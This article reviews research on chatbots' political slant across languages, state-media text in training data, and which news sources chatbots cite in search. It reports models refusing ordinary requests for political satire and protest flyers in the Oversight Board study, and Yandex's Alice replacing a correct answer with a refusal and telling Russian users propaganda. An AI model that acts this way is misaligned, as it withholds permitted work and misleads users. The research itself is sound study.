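In countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers, people tended to view Russia more favorably and governments tended to give Ukraine less aid. Many countries share a language and so are not independent cases, but the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with the same set of languages. Removing any one pair of statements made little difference, and all three models showed the same broad pattern.

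Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may partly explain the correlations, since both sides spread their accounts into other languages and some of that text ends up in the training data. This is possible, and there is separate evidence that state-coordinated media reaches training text. But Polish newspapers and the Polish government that sends the aid have their own reasons to distrust Russia, so a model that learned from ordinary Polish journalism would produce the same pattern without a propaganda campaign. Chupilkin did not trace any account through the training text and says that doing so would take a different kind of study.

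### Different politics, or weaker command of the language?

Part of the spread could come from poor comprehension. A model that only half understands a statement may give it a middling score, whichever side the statement supports. If that happens with both statements in a pair, the balance moves towards zero, which on this scale looks like a move towards Russia.

Sango's balance of −27 is the one most likely to reflect misunderstanding. If a model had the average balance of about −48 on statements it understood and no preference on the rest, it would have to misunderstand about 43% of the statements to reach −27. That is a large share, but it is possible for a language with so little text online.

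The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score, at −38.3. If this is the average of its two official languages, Sango and French, then French must score about −49, close to the world average, and the country's position would be due entirely to Sango. Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos are also near that end. Chupilkin points to military ties between Russia and several of these countries, but the Maldives and Laos also have national languages, Dhivehi and Lao, with comparatively little text for models to learn from.

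Translation adds to the problem. A program translated all the statements, and Chupilkin notes that the automatic checks don't establish that the statements mean the same thing in every language. Even translations into major languages can go wrong. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) used machine translation for questions about international disputes. In English, one question is which side is justified in the war in Ukraine, but the printed Russian version has no word for "justified" and means roughly which side "came out" in the conflict. Similar mistakes are surely more common in Sango or Dzongkha.

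The models' weaker grasp of some languages can't explain everything, though. Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland have the most pro-Ukrainian scores after Ukraine itself, even though Estonian has only about a million speakers. Mandarin leans less towards Ukraine than Swedish does, despite having an enormous amount of text. The correlation with aid, which covers mostly rich countries whose languages the models know well, is the strongest of the three, while the correlation with UN votes, which covers nearly every country and therefore most of the small languages, is the weakest. Poor comprehension would be more likely to produce the reverse.

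Politics probably explains much of the difference between well-documented languages, but results for the least-documented ones are probably unreliable. Control statements about plain facts of geography or arithmetic would help to separate the effect of politics from that of poor comprehension. If agreement with them also drifted towards the middle in Sango, poor comprehension would be the likelier cause.

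A language can also get worse answers because developers did less post-training in it. Jewish Insider's *AI models more lax with antisemitism when engaging in Persian* (July 2026) reported a test by the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. In Persian, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok hedged about or missed antisemitic framings that they rejected outright in English. Persian is widely spoken, and the models conversed in it without trouble. Less post-training in Persian would fit this result, although the Persian training text could also contribute.

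### When the language makes little difference

Outside wars and territorial disputes, the language of a question can make almost no difference to the answer. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) prompted models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from voting advice applications, websites that help people find the party closest to their views. Of 15 models, the researchers kept the six whose answers changed least when the question was reworded.

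The models' answers in English did not differ significantly overall on the left–right scale from those in the other four languages. They did differ on a few issues. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were somewhat more favourable to environmental protection than those in English. But the models did not reproduce the differences that opinion surveys find between the countries where people speak these languages. This counts against the idea that a chatbot simply adopts the views of people who speak the user's language.

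Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the models to lean left or right, using only English party manifestos. The opinions in the models' answers moved by almost the same amount in all five languages, so the answers seem to reflect one set of political opinions shared across languages. A developer can therefore shift the politics of a model's German answers without using any German text. The shared opinions may also help explain why answers about Ukraine lean the same way in all 112 languages.

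GPT-3.5, the model behind the airstrike results, was one of the six and showed only scattered differences between languages. So the same model's answers can differ greatly between languages on one subject and very little on another. Western European countries share much of their news, and a question about environmental policy doesn't depend on whether anyone reported a particular event, as a question about an airstrike in Midyat does.

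Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found a similar division on a larger scale. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, with plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. Answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar. Russian answers were relatively more favourable to figures who supported Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese answers to those who supported China.

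The models are now two years old, but the method is closer to ordinary use than asking a chatbot to score political statements, because the first question doesn't ask for an opinion. However, each model graded its own answers in the language being tested, so a Russian answer may look more favorable partly because the model grades more generously in Russian.

Comparing answers in the two Chinese scripts helps separate politics from language skills. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o to rate world leaders and countries in English and in both scripts. DeepSeek's ratings differed significantly between the two scripts, and ratings of China and its president, Xi Jinping, were higher in Chinese than in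 English. A model is unlikely to understand one script much worse than the other, so differences in what is published in each are a more plausible cause. With more than a thousand ratings, however, even a difference too small to matter to users can be statistically significant.

### Disputes in which the answer changes sides

The language of a prompt sometimes reverses a chatbot's answer, which is easier to notice than a change in tone or degree. Alali and colleagues put 24 political questions to nine models, including GPT-5, and usually offered two sides to choose from. Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, and seven of the models could answer the translated questions. In 18 of these 49 combinations of issue and model (36.7%), the model switched sides when the language changed. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when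 asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

Other answers did not change. Whatever the researchers tried, all nine models described Palestinians as oppressed and the 2017 blockade of Qatar as unjustified. None of the seven models that could answer the translated questions changed sides on the war in Ukraine either.

This last result agrees with Chupilkin more than it first appears to. A model that supports Ukraine strongly in Ukrainian and moderately in Russian will choose Ukraine in both languages if it has only two options, so the two-way question shows no language effect even though the scale shows a 25-point difference. Studies that report little or no effect may therefore have used a measure too coarse to detect one, and those that report a large effect may be describing a change in how strongly a model supports one side, rather than in which side it supports.

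The rest of the world has also written far less about the Aegean dispute than about the war in Ukraine, which is covered extensively in English and many other languages. Most of what a model learns about the Aegean islands may come from Greek and Turkish sources that disagree, with little else to settle the matter. If so, the prompt language would influence answers most in disputes that matter greatly to two countries and little to anyone else, where most users also have the least background knowledge to judge an answer. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

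Newer or larger models can also change position with the language of the prompt, though some do so less often. Prompting in a local language changed GPT-5's position on three issues, Grok-3-mini's on one and DeepSeek's on seven. GPT-5 also changed position on three issues when given a short argument for the opposite side, and on four when given arguments for both sides.

An explicit instruction can affect an answer much more than the language of the question does. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models short American and Chinese accounts of 14 historical disputes and asked which was correct. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. Unlike someone who gives that instruction, a person who simply writes in Turkish has no warning of what kind of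 answer to expect.

### Censorship, rewording and hidden reasoning

Some differences between languages come from rules a company has imposed, not from what a model has learned. Policy Genome, a project that examines chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, asked six chatbots seven questions based on Russian propaganda, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Its founder, Samokhodskyi, found that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, told Russian-speaking users that Ukraine had started the war and that the massacre in Bucha was staged.

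When asked in English, Alice refused to answer, with one exception described in *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Asked whether the massacre was staged, Alice began with a factually correct reply, then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. The model could evidently produce the right answer, but something else blocked it, which studying Russian training text would not have predicted.

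The Western chatbots in the same test were reliable on the whole. DeepSeek mostly answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian, two of its seven answers (29%) endorsed Kremlin propaganda and another (14%) gave misleading facts. Seven questions are too few to measure how often DeepSeek misleads people, but the results are a reason to test it more thoroughly in Russian.

The same language can push different models in different directions. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) ran a simulated international crisis in different languages and found that, in Turkish, Llama-4 became much more coercive, Gemini 3.1 Pro became less coercive by about the same amount, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. A war game is very different from a news question, but the result suggests that averaging several models together can be misleading, because opposite effects can cancel out and leave an average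 near zero.

Chatbots also change their answers when the wording changes within one language, and any comparison between languages has to allow for this. All nine models in the study by Alali and colleagues reversed themselves at least once when the researchers paraphrased a question. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of instability while testing how models judge identical war crimes by different countries. Rewording only the opening sentence of a prompt produced substantial inconsistency, though swapping the countries produced more.

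Translating a question also rewords it. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated each question 50 times but used only one wording per language, so they can't fully separate the effect of Hebrew from that of a particular Hebrew sentence. This risk is reduced because they had 50 airstrikes for each conflict and the gap was in the predicted direction in both. The problem is more serious for someone who asks one question in two languages and gets two different answers. To learn whether the language caused the difference, that person would also need to try a few wordings in each language.

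Many recent chatbots also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning may matter more than the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. One of the models, when prompted in English to reason in Japanese, recommended a launch in 37% of cases instead of 93%. Its Japanese reasoning also included moral considerations that were not in the prompt, such as the millions of lives at stake.

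Five of the nine models showed no language effect, but they recommended a launch in almost every condition, so an effect would have been hard to detect. If the finding carries over to news, a chatbot that reasons in English before it replies in Kurdish may give an answer closer to its English one than GPT-3.5 did.

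## How government-controlled news reaches the training text

Most studies across languages compare only the chatbots' answers, so they can't show whether a difference came from the news, other text in that language or post-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the path from the Chinese government to the chatbot's answer in six linked studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*.

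The researchers chose China partly because its government intervenes in the news in a way that they can trace. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends out scripts, and both party and commercial newspapers print them. In earlier work, some of the same researchers identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that appeared to follow such scripts. To these they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's president, Xi Jinping. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Publicity Department. The researchers call both sets state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it.

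A script from the department is hard to recognise in a commercial newspaper, even in search results, because only the newspaper's name appears beside the headline. A suspicious reader can still search for a sentence from the article to see whether other papers printed it word for word, but this check no longer works once a chatbot has paraphrased the script.

### Scripts in Chinese web text

Outsiders don't know exactly what text commercial models learned from, so the first study used CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains about 189 million documents. The researchers compared these with the state-coordinated articles by looking for shared sequences of five words, and counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this fairly low threshold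 because saved web pages also contain advertisements and other clutter. But when two assistants read pairs just above the threshold, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues note that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison somewhat understates how much Wikipedia text is in CulturaX, which keeps only one copy of duplicated text and may have kept another site's copy of a Wikipedia article. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text instead of its web address, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common.

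The share is much higher in text about politics. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the term, while the rates for football and the weather were close to the average. A model that learns about Chinese politics from this text will often learn the government's wording. Because many outlets print the same script, its errors are consistent, and Krestnikov's models learned consistent errors most readily.

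Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of the State Council and the Xinhua news agency, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Most matching pages share passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting it in full. Waight and colleagues think crawlers collect some newspapers that must carry the scripts, but that more of the matches come from official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet.

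A developer who removed every known government and news site from the training text would still keep about 88% of the matches. The true figure may be lower, since the researchers' list of sites probably has gaps. The record of where a statement came from can also be lost before training starts. Even if a model could identify the page where it learned a sentence, that page might be the biotech company's. But a match doesn't prove that a page supports the government, because people also quote official phrases to discuss or mock them.

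The second study tested whether such text had reached commercial models. The researchers selected 1,000 20-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave a model the first ten words of each, and compared its continuation with the remaining ten. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did so at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, including some standard legal notices that appear on many sites.

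One of the completed phrases lists the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds", party slogans that appear together in a fixed order. A model could have learned these slogans from many kinds of pages, so completing the phrase doesn't prove that it learned from scripted news. So the researchers repeated the test with longer phrases and with short passages chosen at random from widely printed scripts, and the models reproduced some of those too.

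### What extra training on scripts does

Text can be in the training data without noticeably affecting the answers. To measure its effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters trained on very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this three times, once with scripted news, once with state-controlled news that had no script, and once with general web text from CulturaX. They gave each version the same post-training in English, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's.

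After 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. One question shows how much the answers could change after all 64,000 documents.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
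| State-controlled news without a script | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy |

All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government. Part of the scripts' effect comes from their being in Chinese, because people who write in Chinese tend to view China more favourably than people who write in English. But the scripts had a larger effect than general Chinese web text, so the language doesn't explain all of it.

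Scripted news might also sound positive simply because it covers flattering subjects, such as party meetings and economic growth, so the researchers matched the unscripted news to it by topic, year and length. The remaining difference must come mostly from how the articles present those subjects. Both sets came from state-controlled media, so the comparison isolates the effect of the script and probably understates the overall effect of state control. A comparison with independent Chinese reporting on the same events would have come closer to measuring that overall effect.

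The extra training also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat weaker in Korean. These share, in that order, fewer and fewer characters, or pieces of text, with the simplified Chinese of the training documents. The effect of slanted text seems to spread most easily between languages that have more of these pieces in common, which may also explain why the effect of English manifestos in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues carried over to other Western European languages.

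It is less clear how far the experiment's results apply to ChatGPT. Text tends to have more influence on a model when it comes late in training, and here the state-controlled text came last. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese that 6,400 articles could make a big difference, whereas a commercial model has been trained on far more Chinese text of many kinds. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they used an even smaller version, with 8 billion parameters. Their experiment is good evidence that scripts can push a model towards the government's position, but it can't show how far they have pushed a commercial one.

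### Commercial models in Chinese and beyond

If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt. The assistants read both answers in the same language, after translation, so they could not tell which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

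The 75.3% measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A slightly warmer description counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy. The 52.8% combines some questions where the assistants tended to prefer the Chinese version with others where they tended to prefer the English one.

The researchers extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using language models as judges. The gap between languages was wider in larger models. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus, and 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States and Britain, so it is unlikely that the models are just more polite in Chinese. The choice of developer could matter even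 more than the choice of language, since DeepSeek-R1's answers were more pro-China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions.

Researchers' questions may differ from what people actually ask, so the fifth study used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between Chinese and English appeared again. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, only 30% asked for information or opinions, while half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. A slant can therefore reach people who never asked the chatbot a question, through text it wrote for someone else.

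In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. This rule excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, which mix media from many countries. They asked about 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking by Reporters Without Borders. In countries with less press freedom, the answer in the national language was more often the more favourable of the two.

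Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, such as how well models may know their languages. The researchers partly addressed this by asking about the United States and China in all the same languages. The pattern did not appear, so weak language skills or a generally positive tone can't easily explain it. Comparing against Spanish or Chinese instead of English also made little difference. National pride in ordinary writing could still explain the pattern. Nobody has searched Turkmen or Vietnamese training text for government scripts, as the researchers did for Chinese.

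Waight and colleagues concede most of this. They describe the result across countries as a correlation, say that each study has other and possibly more innocent explanations, and acknowledge that they can't compare a commercial model with a version that never learned from state-controlled media. They argue that state control explains all six results better than any one alternative does. This seems right for China, because they found the scripts in web text and signs of them in commercial models, and showed that such text can change a model's answers. For the other countries, the argument depends on their resemblance to China.

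The researchers expect any institution to have this kind of influence if it publishes a lot, repeats its phrases consistently and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. In a smaller test, they found signs that national vaccination schedules influence models' answers in a similar way. The mechanism isn't harmful in itself, since a parent would presumably want the answer to follow the national schedule. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that there is no evidence that governments set out to influence chatbots in the past, but they expect governments to try.

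### The same tests on newer models

Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models from 2026 and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions.

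The pattern across countries also held. Messing, a member of the team, reports that the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be compared with those in English (a correlation of −0.89). Messing counts 38 countries instead of 37, probably because the chart in *Cross-National Audit* includes China as a reference point.

Unlike the original studies, the new ones exclude any question that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the cross-country questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result covers only about two thirds of those questions.

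Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory. This is plausible because larger models generally memorise more, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to four times as much, and a match anywhere in the text counted. Only the newer models were told to continue the phrase without comment. The comparison between state-coordinated and general phrases is more reliable, since the same rules applied to both, and the newer models still completed the state-coordinated ones at least as often.

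DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons. This figure understates the model's slant, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China and described the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by also comparing different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

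A user who checks a chatbot by asking a question in two languages could mistake agreement between the answers for balance. Waight and colleagues warn that companies could remove the gap between languages, for example by having the model translate questions behind the scenes, without removing the influence of state media. The check would then find no difference, although the slanted text would still be in the training text.

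The evidence that newer models behave the same way is strong. But the training experiment was not repeated, so the evidence about the cause still comes from two small, older models.

### Do free media make open societies look worse?

A free press criticises its own government much more than a controlled press does, so a model trained on both might give answers that are too harsh on open societies. The sixth study by Waight and colleagues contains a hint of this. For the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or, in some models, slightly less favourable. The researchers connect this to evidence that competition between news outlets can increase the demand for negative news.

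In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) asked six models the 117 questions that Reporters Without Borders uses for its press freedom index, for each of 180 countries, and scored the answers in almost the same way as the index. ChatGPT rated press freedom lower than the index's experts did in 97% of the countries. For the other five models, the figure ranged from 71% for DeepSeek to 96% for Gemini.

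ChatGPT's press freedom scores were on average about 17 points lower than the experts', on a scale of about 100 points. These lower scores do not mean that ChatGPT rated press freedom negatively in nearly every country. A country that gets 73 instead of 90 is underrated, but 73 still indicates a fairly free press.

Loaiza and colleagues also found that the models' scores fell furthest below the experts' for the freest countries. They believe this is because journalists in free countries can report on threats to the press, which adds bad news to the training text, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. They did not examine any training text to test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were unsure and avoided extreme scores. Their scores rose by only about 7.5 points for every 10-point rise in the experts' score. Any unsure rater who avoids extremes will produce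 this pattern, whatever news they have read, because avoiding the top of the scale lowers the scores of the freest countries most.

The models' ratings of their home countries also don't fit the media explanation neatly. ChatGPT and Gemini rated the United States about 8 and 10 points higher, respectively, than their treatment of other countries would predict, even though American journalists write a great deal about threats to their own freedom. DeepSeek rated China almost 20 points above the experts' score. China's controlled media could explain DeepSeek's rating, but post-training could explain all three ratings, and Loaiza and colleagues suggest that it contributed. A better test would compare the models' errors with the amount of critical reporting about each country in an open collection of training text.

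Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (July 2026) provides less evidence than its title suggests. The research it covered, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), mainly measured whether models would write criticism at all, not how harshly they judged anyone. The Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of the requests about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about five that don't. The second group includes Chile, Japan and Taiwan as well as Britain and the United States, so "Western" in the Euronews title is not quite accurate.

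When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to tell users to support the governments that allow criticism than the restrictive ones. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but often because protesting could be dangerous. Their answers on whether a leader or government had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results do not suggest that the models are biased against open societies.

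The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause of the refusals, but its results suggest that the media probably isn't the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of requests about the others, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. These models probably learned from many of the same web pages, so such a large difference points to post-training and company policy. Taiwan is another exception, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused almost half of the requests about it even though its press is free. Caution about the dispute between Taiwan and China would explain those refusals better than a lack of critical news.

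There is much stronger evidence that controlled media make chatbot answers more favourable to governments than that free media make them less favourable. If both effects exist, open and closed societies would seem more alike to users who ask in their own language, because the answers would be more favourable to governments in closed societies and less favourable to those in open ones.

### What keeps news out of the training text

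A government can increase its share of the training text by publishing more or by leaving its pages open while other publishers restrict access to theirs. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned media have not suffered the financial losses of newspapers in democracies and often don't put their articles behind a paywall. Independent newspapers need subscribers, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work without payment.

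Many publishers also try to keep AI crawlers away, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers that should stay out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and on sites known for misinformation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones shut out at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites added many restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites that shut out an AI crawler stayed below 10%.

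Reputable outlets clearly block crawlers more than misinformation sites do, but these figures don't show how much news is missing from the training text. A site that blocks one crawler may allow another, and robots.txt is only a request, which a crawler can ignore unless the site also blocks it by technical means. Adding a rule to robots.txt doesn't remove pages that a company has already collected. Other websites may also have quoted or summarised a newspaper's article, in which case its facts can reach the model without the newspaper's name.

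The comparison also doesn't cover state media as such, which are not the same as misinformation sites. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes the same imbalance for state media. According to FDD, prominent Western outlets charge for access and mostly block AI companies that don't pay, while state media remain open. This fits Waight and colleagues' explanation, but neither they nor FDD counted how many state outlets block crawlers.

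The web pages in CulturaX date from about the beginning of 2023 or earlier, before most of these restrictions, so the recent blocking can't explain the 1.64% match rate. If independent Chinese-language outlets have since blocked crawlers and state media have not, state media's share of newer collections could be higher, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Licensing deals can restore some of the missing journalism. OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, so FDD's statement that leading AI companies do not pay for access is too broad, though many publishers have no such deal. The terms are mostly secret, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company uses an article to train a model, to answer a question through retrieval, or both. They also can't tell how much weight licensed text gets in training compared with the text the company collected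 for free.

Such deals probably help large publishers in widely spoken languages most, because AI companies have many paying customers who use those languages. English already has the most text from competing outlets, so one more archive changes the balance less than it would in Kurdish or Turkmen. A small independent site in either of those two languages has little chance of a deal. If it blocks crawlers to protect its income, government-controlled news makes up a larger share of the training text in that language.

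## Which news sites chatbots read and cite when they search the web

Searching the web lets a chatbot use news that wasn't in its training text. Without search, it would have almost no information about last week's events. Search also gives the user links to check, but those links result from a series of choices, most of which the model makes out of the user's sight.

### From the question to the links

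When a voter asks a chatbot about a Senate race, the model first decides whether to search the web. If it searches, it writes its own queries, often several for one question, and a search engine returns a list of pages for each. The model reads some of these pages, cites a few, and selects facts for the answer. With a traditional search engine, the voter would make most of these choices.

| Choice | Who makes it in classical search | What a chatbot user usually sees |
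|---|---|---|
| What to search for | The user | The queries, in some products |
| Which pages come back | The search engine | Little or nothing |
| Which pages to read | The user | A list of pages, in some products |
| Which pages to cite | The user, if they pass the facts on | The links |
| What to keep from them | The user | Only what the model kept |

Users can see more of this process in some products than in others. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, mention that Grok had begun to display its reasoning and search steps. Yet 82% of the Grok answers they collected cited no website, as did 38% of Gemini's. Links may have become more common since then. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports 1,571,181 citations in 151,872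 answers about the American midterm elections, about ten per answer. Election questions probably also require more searching than the queries Zhang and colleagues used, many of which were about entertainment and sport.

A chatbot that relies on a search engine can inherit bias from the engine's ranking. Zhang and colleagues looked at websites that appeared both in an AI answer and on the first page of Google or Bing results for the same query. More of these sites ranked first than in any other position (23% on Bing and 15% on Google). The AI services also tended to cite pages that were easier to read, which could favour short news items over long investigations or court documents.

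The model's choice of which details to keep from a page is the hardest to check. In the earlier example, two newspapers reported differently on an airstrike that killed a commander and four members of the family next door. A chatbot could read and link to both reports but mention only the commander. The list of sources would look balanced, but the user would have to open the second link to learn about the family.

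### Five models and 35 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, tracked several of these choices during the 2026 midterms for the newsletter Free Systems. Every day for 18 days, through Election Day, they asked five AI models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model per race per day.

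The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%. GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions and rarely for polls, while Grok searched for a mix of topics, including how to vote. People have long complained that newspapers cover elections as horse races, and a model that searches mainly for polls could easily do the same. The user would see an informative answer about who was ahead, with good links, and might not notice that the model had never looked up what the candidates proposed.

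The models also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

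It isn't obvious which of these habits is better. A campaign website is partisan, but readers know whose side it is on, and it is good evidence of what a candidate promises. A news report may include the opponent's objections, but a journalist has also chosen what to leave out.

Four of the models each favoured one news outlet: the Associated Press (AP) for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Yahoo republishes many other outlets' stories, so a reader who sees it cited learns little about who wrote the report.

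When Miyazaki and Thompson compared answers to the same question on the same day, most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common. If two answers cite six sources each and share one, they cite 11 different sources in total, so the overlap is 9%. A typical pair of short answers would therefore share one source or none, if the researchers measured overlap this way.

Random variation is unlikely to explain such a low overlap. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini for news on ten topics. The median overlap between its lists of links was 80%, or roughly nine shared links for two lists of ten. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but if newer ones are similarly consistent, asking a different chatbot will bring up more new sources than asking the same one again.

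That makes a second chatbot more useful as a check when both search the web than when both answer from training text with similar coverage of events and similar gaps. But the 10% figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because chatbots can cite different sites for the same reporting. For example, one might link to an AP report on AP's site and another to the same report on Yahoo.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

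During the midterms, political groups ran websites under names that seemed meant to sound familiar. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local news, six on the left and six on the right. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* in September 2026.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers cited at least one partisan news site. Only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, even if other links appeared afterwards.

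Judging by the percentages, each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of them, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably not due to chance, but most of the smaller differences could be. NewsGuard chose questions that involved partisan sites, so the 48.2% is not the share of all election answers that cite them.

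Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These add up to exactly 48.2%, the share of answers that cited either kind, so it seems that no answer cited both. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which would give a search engine more of their pages to find.

Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a *Politico* passage in which the analysts write that voters are getting partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries". A count of citations can't establish that by itself, because a chatbot might cite a partisan site only for the date of a debate.

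NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and one of its staff said on News Over Noise, a Penn State programme about news literacy, that the ratings are one of NewsGuard's biggest products. This interest is more a reason to look closely at how NewsGuard chose the sites and questions than to doubt the counts, because anyone can repeat the questions and count the links.

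A voter could read the names of two of the sites and still not know who is behind them. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. The *Juneau Independent*, a separate publication, identified both groups in its reporting and had to explain that it had no connection to the similarly named Alaska Independent.

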